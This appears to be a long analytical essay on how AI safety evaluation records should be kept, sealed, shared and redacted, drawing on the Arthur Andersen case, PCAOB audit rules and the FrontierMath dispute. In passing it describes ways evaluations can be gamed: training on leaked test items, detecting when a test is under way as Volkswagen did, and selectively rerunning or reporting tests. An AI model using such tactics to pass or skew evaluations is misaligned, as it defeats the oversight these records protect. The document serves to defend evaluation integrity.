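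In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes the opinion's remark that "it is striking how little culpability the instructions required". The Court did not decide that the shredding had been innocent. Greenhouse, in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*, called the decision little more than a Pyrrhic victory because Andersen, which once had 28,000 US employees, had already shrunk to a skeleton staff. Duncan, who had pleaded guilty in 2002, later withdrew his plea.

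Andersen was large and rich, so more money for storage wouldn't have saved the papers. Even if Andersen had followed its policy carefully, it would have lost the drafts, which are where an outsider would look for signs that the auditors had changed their minds under pressure. A copy held elsewhere would have helped, especially if Andersen had deposited it before anyone expected an investigation. One case can't show how often auditors destroy evidence, and any count would miss files destroyed without a scandal. But it does show that an auditor with a strong business reason to keep records can still destroy them when it has more to fear from what they contain.

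### Governments, repositories and split copies

A government body is more likely than a young non-profit to still exist in ten years. Some government bodies already have relevant records. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, which must have produced a good deal of evidence. A government body can also have secure facilities for material that no private organisation should keep, such as a working method for evading DNA screening.

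A government body's purposes can change. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including evaluations of adversaries' AI systems. An archive may survive such a change but be of little use to someone who wants help with an old evaluation of an American model. Public-records laws apply to government bodies, but the exemptions for trade secrets and security cover much of what evaluators produce, and the US government is secretive about its own tests.

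Governments are not neutral either. They buy AI models, want their own countries' developers to succeed, and may have advised that a particular model was safe. An institute that tested a model and missed the danger would have some of the same motives as Andersen. Developers might also share less with a government tester if they expected its files to reach a regulator, and they are free to share less under the voluntary British and American agreements.

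An independent repository could avoid many of these conflicts. Bucknall and colleagues' closest proposal is a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They warn that developers may resist giving up control, and that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased.

A repository could only store the records, with the evaluator encrypting them before deposit so that the repository can't read them. This reduces the damage from a burglary and removes most of the temptation to tamper with particular results. The parties can also split the decryption key among three holders so that any two of them can decrypt the records. Then no holder can read the records alone or block access by refusing to cooperate.

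A repository that can't read its files can't tell whether a deposit is complete. An evaluator could leave out embarrassing records, or the developer could supply the wrong server logs, and nobody might notice for years. Someone who can read the records therefore has to check them against an inventory before they are sealed. The repository also needs an income that doesn't depend on keeping developers happy. A fee paid at deposit that covers the whole retention period would help the repository stay independent and survive.

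Keeping copies with several custodians is the best protection against loss. If the SEC or a repository had held a copy of Andersen's working papers from the start, shredding them would have been mostly pointless. But a thief needs to break into only one of the places that hold a copy. If two copies differ, dated digital fingerprints can show which is the original. It makes sense to copy scores and reports widely, but to make very few copies of hazardous transcripts.

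### Who should hold the secret test items

Choosing who holds the test items is harder because the main party that must not have them is the developer, which could train a model on them. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as one half of a "mutual privacy problem". They define each side's private set as everything it wants to hide from the other, and its required set as everything it needs from the other. A privacy problem exists when one side's private set overlaps with the other's required set, and it is mutual when this happens in both directions.

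In an AI evaluation, the developer and the evaluator often both have information to hide from each other. The developer wants to hide the model's weights and architecture (its internal design), its training data, and how its safeguards work, because competitors could copy these or attackers could exploit them. The evaluator may need some of this information to interpret its results. If a model solves a difficult chemistry problem, for instance, the evaluator would like to know whether the training data contained a similar one. The evaluator wants to hide its test items and sometimes its scoring method. The developer has no real need for the test items, but it needs some assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and not extracting secrets. The obvious way to get this is to monitor what the evaluator types, but that exposes the test items.

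The usual method of access makes the conflict worse because it sends the evaluator's questions through the developer's servers. Even if the developer promises not to store them, the evaluator has no obvious way to check. Bucknall and colleagues cite the benchmark ARC-AGI, whose creators tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set off the developer's systems.

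Knowing the test procedure can be enough to cheat without knowing the questions. Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and then changed how the emission controls worked. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and still controls the system.

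However, auditors who keep their methods secret from the developer may miss problems. After seeing an audit report from the group now known as METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but suggest that developers could help by giving evaluators more access and information. The evaluators might then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may be worth the lost time.

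Secure enclaves may eventually ease the problem. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that can run a program without letting the machine's owner see inside. In principle, an evaluator could run its questions on a developer's model there without either side seeing the other's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues describe one early demonstration from 2024, but it could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. They knew of no work that could guarantee that a developer wasn't logging an evaluator's questions.

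Until such tools are ready, the evaluator should keep the test items and marking information, the developer should keep the model, and someone who doesn't train AI models should keep a sealed copy of the items. Once the evaluator has sent a question to a developer's servers, it should treat the question as partly exposed. It should save its most valuable questions for tests where an uncontaminated result matters most.

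### FrontierMath and the limits of a promise

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on it. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to much of it.

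The arrangement became a public dispute in January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to it. By 21 January, Fortune had covered the controversy in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports the post's claim that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, but that most had believed their work would stay private and only Epoch would use it.

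Epoch first replied, in the discussion of that post, that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions but not a separate "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set". Epoch also said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the material.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch could test any developer's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

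Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. It then named OpenAI as a funder but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch acknowledged that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

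In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements in the holdout set, whereas a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. Withholding the solutions prevents a developer from copying the answers, but it would be only a modest obstacle to a wealthy company that wanted to cheat. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days, so the company could pay mathematicians to solve all 50 holdout problems within weeks.

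None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The Decoder quoted Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. He was probably right on both counts. Even if OpenAI was honest, it had left outsiders to take its word, and a verbal promise gave them no document to examine.

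OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. According to the same page, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. Most of the problems were private, so few outsiders could have found the mistakes earlier. A custodian of secret test problems therefore needs to let a few trusted specialists check them. It also needs to keep the old versions so that people can later work out what an old score measured.

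The FrontierMath contract also shows that asking who holds the test material is too vague. Epoch had the problems, but OpenAI owned them and controlled whether Epoch could share them. A contract for a safety evaluation should settle possession, ownership and permission to share separately, before anyone writes the test items.

### An allocation for one evaluation

An auditor might later use the results of a biology evaluation like SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the developer followed its own safety framework. For such an evaluation, the parties could agree to keep the records for ten years, and the developer could pay a repository in advance to store encrypted copies. The evaluator, the auditor and a government testing institute, but not the developer, would each hold part of the decryption key. Any two of them could open the files in circumstances that the contract specifies,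 such as a court order or a serious accident.

| Record | Main custodian | Second copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Evaluator | Repository, sealed | The developer could train on them; the copy survives if the evaluator closes |
| Identity of the model version | Developer, which keeps the model itself | Evaluator and repository keep an identifier and digital fingerprint | The weights are too valuable to move, but outsiders need to know if the developer substitutes another version |
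| Settings | Evaluator for its own set-up; developer for its servers | Repository, from both | Neither side has the whole set-up, and scores depend on it |
| Transcripts | Evaluator | Repository, sealed; government institute instead for hazardous ones | They are the best evidence of what the model did, and some are unsafe to store widely |
| Scoring code and answer keys | Evaluator | Repository, sealed | The same risk as test items, and nobody can check a score without them |
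| Scores | Evaluator | Developer, auditor and repository | They are less sensitive, and wide copying makes a later change obvious |
| Working papers | Whoever wrote them: auditor or evaluator | Repository, sealed | The author needs them, but may one day want to lose them |
| Correspondence and drafts | Each side keeps its own | Repository, from each side | A message missing from one set should appear in the other |
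| Full report | Auditor or evaluator | Developer and repository; regulator where the law or contract allows | The author must be able to defend it, and the developer must act on it |
| Public version | Developer's website | Author's website and a public archive | Readers should still find it if the developer takes it down |

The evaluator and the auditor should each deposit their records when they deliver their reports. At that point nobody knows whether there will be an accident or a lawsuit, so nobody has much reason to remove anything from the file. Before the deposits are sealed, the evaluator and the auditor check each other's against an inventory, and the developer confirms the entries for its own records. The auditor can read the test items because it has promised not to pass them on.

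The model itself is the hardest record to secure, because only the developer can reasonably keep it. The contract should therefore require the developer to preserve the exact version that the evaluator tested, and the software needed to run it, for a stated period. Storage costs very little compared with training, so a developer that refuses should have to give a reason other than expense. The contract should also require the developer to preserve any of the model's reasoning that it recorded but did not share. The developer can deposit a sealed copy without showing it to the evaluator, as long as it encrypts that file separately and gives the key to the government institute.

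If no suitable repository exists, a law firm or a second evaluator could hold the sealed files. A law firm that also represents the developer or an evaluator competing for the developer's next contract would be a bad choice. A small evaluator that can't get all these terms should at least insist on keeping its own transcripts and storing a copy of its working papers elsewhere. It can negotiate over the scores and the report later, because the developer will usually keep those anyway.

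Suppose the evaluator runs out of money in the fourth year and a court asks about the model in the sixth. By then, the evaluator's laptops are gone and its staff have found other jobs. The auditor and the government institute combine their parts of the key to open the repository's file, which contains the test items, scoring code, transcripts and notes. The institute supplies the hazardous transcripts from its own secure store. The court's experts check the fingerprint of the developer's preserved model, then rerun the original tests. If the developer says it has lost the model, the experts can still read its original answers in the transcripts.

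## Keeping records so that others can check them later

Experts who open an evaluation file after six years may have nobody left to ask about it. The file needs to show what the testers did, why they reached their conclusion, and that nobody has changed the record since. Financial auditors in the United States have had detailed rules for this since 2004, and most of those rules carry over to AI evaluations.

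### The standard for financial audits

*AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the record-keeping rules for audits of listed companies. Its main test is whether "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" could understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. If a gap turns up later, the original auditor can't fill it with an oral explanation alone.

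The auditor must also keep significant information that contradicts the final conclusion, and record disagreements within the team.

The auditor must finish the audit work before releasing the report, and then has at most 14 days to assemble the final file. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the Federal Register (2024). Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter deadline leaves less time for improper changes. The new limit applies to the largest audit firms for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to all other firms a year later.

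After the file is complete, nobody may delete or discard anything in it. The auditor may add material, but must record the date, who prepared it and why it was added.

The auditor must keep the file for at least seven years from the report's release, a requirement the PCAOB traces to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In September, PCAOB (2026) announced a cut from seven years to five, but only for records of a firm's own quality-control system. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved that change on 2 November. The version of PCAOB's *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 has only minor wording changes, which don't affect the rules described here.

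### Registering the tests before they start

An AI evaluator can rerun a test with new prompts until the result looks better, which a financial auditor can't easily do with an audit. Each rerun takes seconds and costs pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. The versions differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of extreme answers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have reported any one of these results with an accurate description of the method. An evaluator could likewise try 20 set-ups and report only the one in which a model looked safe, and the file for that test would look complete.

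Preregistration makes this harder. Before testing starts, the evaluator deposits a dated plan that sets out the questions, the measures and the results that would count as a pass or a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI audits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A third party is usually the better choice for a safety test, because a public plan could give away the questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist question on whether the designers registered their plans before they built the test.

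Vaccaro's template includes the exact prompts, the rules for handling refusals and malformed answers, and how many prompts the researcher tried while developing the experiment. If another AI model marks the answers, the plan must also give that model's version and instructions. A safety evaluator should add how many runs there are and number them in sequence, so that a missing run leaves a gap.

An evaluator could still run the tests first and register them afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The researchers registered their method on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models that came out later. A safety evaluator can do much the same by depositing its plan before the developer grants access to the new model. The developer's access records would then confirm that the plan came before the tests.

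Plans also change once testing starts. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of methods for ranking prediction models, reports 147 logged amendments and four defective launches that the researchers halted. Because the amendments were logged, readers can find out about them. An AI evaluator should log each amendment with a date, a name and a reason, as a financial auditor does when adding to a file.

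Nobody can script open-ended questioning by experts, which Brundage and colleagues regard as essential for finding new problems. For that part, the plan can name the experts and set how long they will question the model, and the experts have to take good notes. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, though researchers recommend it overall. An evaluator with only four days of access, as SecureBio had for Astra, should write the plan beforehand and reuse most of it from one model to the next.

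### Recording the model, the answers and the scoring

A model's public name is not enough to identify it, because the provider may change the model without changing the name. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to record the exact model version, the interface version and the date of access. If anyone can download the model's weights, researchers can also record a digital fingerprint of the weights file. With a closed model, only the developer can compute that fingerprint, so the developer should give it to the evaluator when testing begins.

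The fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't prove that the developer's servers were running it during the test. A later reviewer can get some evidence of this by giving the preserved model a sample of the original questions. The answers won't match word for word, since models' output is usually partly random, but a large difference in scores would need explaining. The evaluator should also record the safeguards, tools and settings in use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that these match the version customers get.

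The evaluator's software should save each transcript as the test runs, including anything the tools returned. The record should also include runs that crashed or that the evaluator abandoned, and the scoring code with a list of the software versions it depends on. If people marked the answers, the record should include the marks they gave before any discussion.

Before closing the file, evaluators can ask a colleague who didn't work on the evaluation to run the saved code on the saved transcripts. If the colleague can't reproduce the published score, an outsider is unlikely to be able to six years later.

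An auditor that hires a specialist for part of the work also needs the specialist's records. Under AS 1215, the office that issues a financial audit report must keep the supporting papers of other auditors who took part, or have access to them. Before releasing the report, the office must also obtain anything significant in those papers that contradicts the final conclusion.

### Sealing the file with a hash

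A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, produces 64 letters and digits however long the file is. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

The evaluator computes the hash when it closes the file and lodges it with a second party, which records the date. The second party doesn't need to see the file, so this takes little work and reveals little. Years later, a reviewer computes the hash again and compares it with the lodged one. If the two match, the file is unchanged. The second party is necessary because an evaluator with the only copy of the hash could alter the file and compute a new one.

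It is best to hash each record separately, list the hashes, and then hash the list. A reviewer can then check one transcript without opening the others. Very short records need some random characters added before hashing. Otherwise, someone who knew that a record contained only a percentage score could hash every possible score until one matched.

AI evaluators' software creates the transcripts during the test, so evaluators can lodge a hash of them at the end of each day and use the 14 days for notes and correspondence. Later additions go into a new file with its own hash, and the old file stays unchanged.

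A hash can show that a file was altered after the hash was made, but not that something was left out beforehand. If an evaluator deleted 50 embarrassing transcripts and then hashed the file, it would pass every later check. The registered plan helps, because a reviewer who finds 450 transcripts from 500 planned runs can ask about the rest. The developer's server logs may also show how many questions the evaluator sent. But neither would necessarily reveal an unplanned run made through an undisclosed account. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and consider it very difficult to solve. Among other measures, they suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers, who may know what is missing.

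### Logging access and suspending deletion

The custodian should record who opens, copies or adds to the file, when and why. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends logging everything that reviewers do with highly sensitive material, and following recognised standards for chain of custody (the documented history of who has handled a piece of evidence). An administrator who can edit the log could hide someone's access to the file, so the custodian should also regularly lodge a hash of the log with the second party. The log should identify test questions by number instead of quoting them, so that people who read the log can't leak them.

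Routine deletion can also destroy records without any bad intent. Gomez and colleagues give an invented audit finding in which a company's system deleted key incident data under its normal retention rules before an investigation began. To prevent this, the custodian needs a way to suspend deletion quickly, including on backups and staff laptops.

A record holder should suspend deletion as soon as it learns of a serious incident or a likely investigation, rather than wait for a subpoena as Arthur Andersen did. One named person should have the power to suspend deletion and should notify everyone else who holds records, including the developer that has the model. Hurel and colleagues list requirements to destroy data among the protections a contract can include, so the contract must let that person override any such requirement.

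### Checking 10,000 transcripts by reading 299

Suppose an archive contains 10,000 transcripts and the evaluator scored 1% of them wrongly. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need about 1,670 hours to read them all. Reading a random sample of 299 would take about 50 hours and give the reviewer about a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly scored transcript.

To see why, start with the chance of missing them all. Each transcript in the sample has a 99% chance of having the right score. The chance that all 299 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times:

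0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

1 − 0.0495 ≈ 0.95

With 298 transcripts, the chance of missing every error would be just over 5%. The calculation slightly understates the chance of finding an error because it allows the reviewer to draw the same transcript twice. Without repeats, that chance is 95.3%. The size of the archive makes little difference, and a sample of 299 would also be enough for a million transcripts if 1% had wrong scores.

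The number of errors makes a big difference:

| Wrong scores among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 299 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 200 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

A reviewer who finds no errors in the sample can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the scores are wrong, but dozens could still be wrong. If the evaluator wrongly scored only ten transcripts, and those were the ten in which the model gave dangerous help, the sample would probably include none of them. The reviewer should read every transcript that could decide whether the model crossed a danger threshold, and sample the rest.

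A reviewer who recognises only four out of five wrong scores has about a 91% chance of catching an error in this example, rather than 95%. One error also doesn't show whether the mistakes mostly favour the developer, so the reviewer would need to read more transcripts to find out. The sample can't include transcripts that the evaluator removed before sealing the archive, or show that the test was a good one.

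The reviewer should draw the sample only after the evaluator has sealed the file. If the evaluator could predict the selection, it could correct only those transcripts. The reviewer should record how they chose the sample so that someone else can draw the same one. AS 1215 has a similar rule for financial auditors, illustrated by a sample of sales invoices that starts at number 452 and takes every 40th one.

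### Records that are hard to keep

To run a retired model again, the developer needs suitable computer chips as well as the preserved model and its software. Even then, small differences in the equipment can change some answers. The developer should occasionally test that the preserved copy still runs. If nobody can run the model any more, a reviewer can still re-mark its old answers but can't ask it new questions.

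Hosted systems are harder to preserve because the model is only one part of them. The provider may change the filters or hidden instructions from week to week, and a model that searches the web will find different pages. To record the system as it was on the day of the test, the developer can save a dated copy of the settings and the evaluator can save the pages the model retrieved. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusion should lapse or go back for review when the system changes materially.

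Dangerous content should stay out of the ordinary archive, because Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation data and results. The evaluator can remove the hazardous passages from the archived copy and record the full transcript's location and hash. A reviewer who later gets permission to read the full transcript can then use the hash to confirm that it's the original.

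Transcripts may also contain personal data, for example from real users or from volunteers who attempted a task with a model's help. European data protection law generally forbids organisations to keep such data longer than they need it, and lets people have it deleted in some circumstances. The evaluator should replace names with codes before sealing the file and keep the key to the codes elsewhere. If it has to delete a record, it should log the date and the reason. The record's hash stays on the list, so a reviewer can see that a record was deleted.

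### Secure access for later reviewers

Some records need more security than others when they are reviewed. Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access: general auditors read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists examine the most sensitive material in a "clean room", a closed computer environment where they can't export data by copying text to another machine, plugging in a drive or capturing the screen. For the most sensitive items, the reviewer has to go to a secure room at the developer's headquarters. That would be a poor arrangement for investigating the developer, so an independent custodian should provide its own room.

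The custodian can also limit how much a reviewer may query in a given time. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research examined the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

Reviewers still need to take notes. These can stay in the clean room, with a sealed copy in the archive. Before anything leaves the room, somebody has to check it for hazardous details and trade secrets.

All this is slow and fairly expensive. The custodian has to vet reviewers, supervise visits and maintain computers that can run old scoring code. Reviewers may have to travel and work without their usual software. Writing in May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access to frontier models, so the parties may have to negotiate the terms each time. Brundage and colleagues see promise in zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement about data without revealing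 the data, but they say the technique needs more research before anyone can use it at scale.

A small custodian can save money by keeping scores, plans and most correspondence on an ordinary secure system and reserving the clean room for hazardous transcripts and secret test items. It could also share a clean room with other custodians. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each transcript in a sample of 299 would need the room for a little over a week.

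## Deciding what is published and who may see the rest

Few people will visit a clean room, so customers, insurers and journalists will judge a model by what the developer or the evaluator publishes. Somebody therefore has to decide which parts of the file to publish and who may read the rest.

### The harms of keeping records secret

A developer that chooses which results to publish can leave out the bad ones without making a false statement. Suppose a weak safeguard has a 50% chance of passing any one test and a strong safeguard has a 95% chance. If the developer commissions one test and must publish the result, a pass is useful evidence, because a strong safeguard is nearly twice as likely to earn one. If the developer instead commissions four tests and publishes only a single pass, the weak safeguard's chance of producing a pass to publish is:

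1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

The strong safeguard's chance is almost 1, so readers learn very little from seeing the pass. The calculation assumes that the four tests are independent. Tests with similar questions tend to give the same result, which makes this kind of selection less effective but doesn't prevent it.

Secrecy also lets honest mistakes go uncorrected. FrontierMath's faulty problems stayed in use for more than a year while few outsiders could read them. In a safety test, a grading program might count an answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anyone who read a few dozen transcripts would probably notice this error, which can't be detected from the final percentage alone.

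Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. If one developer reports that its model refuses 80% of dangerous requests and another reports 90%, the second developer may have used cruder requests that any model would refuse. To compare the two models, a researcher needs to know the prompts, the number of attempts and the marking rules. An improvement that one developer reports from year to year may likewise come from a change in the test.

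People harmed by a model may lack the evidence they need for a legal claim. They often have to show that the developer was careless, which depends on what it knew and when. The best evidence could be a pre-release test they have never heard of. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but usually only after someone has filed a claim detailed enough to survive an early attempt to dismiss it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that public evaluations would help businesses that build products on a model work out whether a failure came from their own implementation.

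Finally, evaluators who can't read about each other's failures may repeat them. ITPro, in a headline accompanying its article *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by one testing firm, Irregular. It is unclear whether an earlier warning would have prevented any of them. But when an evaluator explains how its test environment failed, others have a reason to check their own.

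### Which records need to stay secret

There are good reasons for confidentiality, but each applies only to some records, and often only to a few passages in them.

| Reason | Records it can cover | What can usually still be public |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for misuse | Transcripts with dangerous answers; some test items, answer keys and expert notes | The kind of danger, the scores, and whether the model crossed a threshold |
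| Security weaknesses | Transcripts of attacks that beat the safeguards; details of filters, monitoring and test environments | How serious the weakness is, and the details once the developer has fixed it |
| Trade secrets | Passages in settings, working papers and reports that reveal the model's design, training data or internal tools | The auditor's conclusion, the scores and the general method |
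| Privacy | Transcripts from real users; names in notes and correspondence | The same records with codes in place of names |
| Keeping tests usable | Test items, answer keys and transcripts that quote them | The subject, the number of questions, and questions no longer in use |

A security weakness often no longer needs to be hidden once the developer fixes it. Software security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. AI evaluators could set a similar deadline, though some weaknesses would need longer. For example, a way of phrasing requests that gets past many developers' safeguards may have no quick fix. But instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous even after the developer fixes its model.

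Trade secrecy is the easiest reason to apply too broadly, because the developer knows best what its competitors could use and few outsiders can contradict it. A developer could truthfully call a poor score commercially sensitive in the sense that customers might leave, but they would be leaving because they had learned something accurate about the product. In a Financial Express opinion piece, a start-up investor similarly distinguishes between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment.

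Publishing even the scores can help an attacker. A table that compares how often different models refuse biology requests shows which model to try. The attacker could learn much the same by trying several models, so this risk is a better reason to delay publication for a few weeks while the developer improves its safeguards than to withhold the table permanently.

A more serious objection is that publicity may discourage testing. A developer that expects every bad result to make the newspapers may commission fewer tests or choose gentler evaluators, especially while most outside testing is voluntary. This is a reason to publish results from every developer on the same terms, so that the developer that looks hardest for problems doesn't appear to have the worst model. If testing stays voluntary, some loss of candour may be unavoidable.

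### Tools between full secrecy and full release

Redaction does the least damage when it removes words rather than whole findings. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model with its safeguards on explained a particular laboratory method in 12 of 50 attempts, after the tester posed as a vaccine researcher. The developer wants to delete the sentence. A narrower redaction would leave this:

"With its safeguards on, the model explained [withheld: misuse] in 12 of 50 attempts, after the tester used [withheld: weakness not yet fixed]."

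The reader still learns that the safeguards failed about a quarter of the time. The labels show why the words are missing, and the evaluator can restore the tester's pretext once the developer has dealt with it. The American state laws let the developer decide what to remove.

The Financial Express piece proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than the developer, should decide what to leave out of the public version when disclosure could enable harm. The developer could still correct errors, supply evidence and point out security risks, but the evaluator would keep control of its technical conclusions. The record would give the reasons for any redactions and state whether there was any material disagreement. This is one writer's proposal, without evidence from a trial, but it addresses a real weakness in the present arrangements, which let a company decide what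 to redact from findings that might embarrass it.

The contract has to name the reviewer who will rule on redactions before any dispute arises. It should also set deadlines, because a developer could otherwise delay a report until interest in the model has passed. For example, the developer might have ten working days to request redactions and the reviewer another ten to decide. The reviewer must be able to read the disputed passages in full and should not be seeking other work from the developer.

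Readers need a public list of all the tests that outsiders have run, because neither redaction labels nor a reviewer would reveal a report that the developer never published. Each entry could give the evaluator, the model, the general subject, the start date, and whether the evaluator has finished and published. Medical researchers register clinical trials partly so that others can tell when results go unpublished. If the developer in the earlier example had been required to list all four tests, readers would have seen one pass and three missing results.

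The evaluator should make the entry when testing starts, before anyone knows the outcome. An entry for an unreleased model may need a code name until launch. The list will be complete only if evaluators report every test, so the custodian should check the list against the registered plans and contracts it holds.

An auditor should also have the right to say when its published report leaves something out. It might write: "At the developer's request, we have left out our results on cybersecurity. They are less favourable than the results published here." This reveals no technical detail but prevents readers from assuming that the published results are typical. The second sentence is the more useful one, and the developer will be more reluctant to allow it. If a contract requires the developer's approval before publication, as one of OpenAI's does, it needs an exception for statements of this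 kind. The auditor should also be free to say publicly if the developer's summary of the report is misleading.

### Who may see the rest

Even a generous public version leaves out material that some people need. The custodian can sort readers by what they need the records for.

| Reader | What they may see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The public | List of tests, public report, scores, reasons for redactions | None |
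| Vetted researchers | Methods, and the transcripts and test items relevant to their question | Approval by the custodian, a confidentiality agreement, and a secure room where needed |
| Later auditors | Earlier reports, working papers and evidence | A current audit, and a ban on using the material for anything else |
| Board committee | Full report, including disagreements and proposed redactions | Delivery directly from the auditor |
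| Regulator | Whatever its legal powers cover | A statute or subpoena, and a duty to protect secrets |
| Court | Whatever is relevant to the case | A court order that limits who may read sensitive documents |

These readers need different records, so a reader with more access than another in one area may have less in another. A court deciding a claim about a weapon may need a hazardous transcript that a board committee has no reason to read. The committee may need to know about a dispute among the auditors that wouldn't help a researcher studying refusal rates.

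If the developer decides which researchers may see the records, it can turn away its critics and still claim that its records are open to outside experts. An independent custodian should therefore approve researchers under published criteria and report how many it has refused. Researchers who get access also need permission to publish their conclusions, after a check for hazardous details, so that others can learn what they found.

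A board committee can delay a release, which no researcher can do. But directors usually learn about the company from its managers, who may have approved the model that the auditor criticises. The auditor should therefore send its report directly to the committee and meet the members without managers present. Even a well-informed committee is a poor substitute for outside readers, because its members have no general duty to warn the public.

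According to ITPro, OpenAI has agreed to give four outside assessors access to saved models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, with public reports to follow. Those reports will contain only a small part of what the assessors see, so what the public learns will still depend on the rules for choosing what to publish.

Unlike the other readers, regulators and courts can compel disclosure, and the wording of their demands affects what a company must hand over. In a subpoena to OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined every non-identical version of a document as a separate document, including drafts and copies with notes or edits. Under that definition, a company can't withhold an earlier, harsher draft as a duplicate of the final report.

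### The US government's undisclosed testing framework

In August 2026, the White House had a framework for voluntary government testing of frontier models but did not plan to publish it. Semafor reported that the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the framework covered cybersecurity risks. The government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the tests would cover only top-tier models from American developers.

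The Cato Institute, relying on an Axios report of 4 August, said the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, which criteria it uses to judge a model, or which "trusted partners" may get early access. The government would also not explain how it reached its decisions.

Cato mainly objected that the public would have to take the word of the White House and the companies. People might suspect officials of favouring a well-connected developer when they cleared a model, or of acting on a political grudge when they objected to one. Cato mentioned the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case that could raise such questions. It also asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage after the government had cleared its model.

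Semafor's columnist agreed that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. But he thought the critics expected too much of the tests, since nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He thought the tests were really meant to give the US government early knowledge of what new models could do. That knowledge could be valuable for cyberattack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private anyway.

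This is a good argument for hiding a finding that a new model can break into a particular kind of system, but a weak one for hiding the definition of a covered model, which Cato thought the government could safely publish. Secrecy also can't do much to stop developers from training their models to pass if, as Cato supposes, those developers know the criteria. A foreign government might learn something from the thresholds American officials chose, so there may be a case for withholding the exact numbers. The names of the evaluators and a general description of the criteria would reveal much less.

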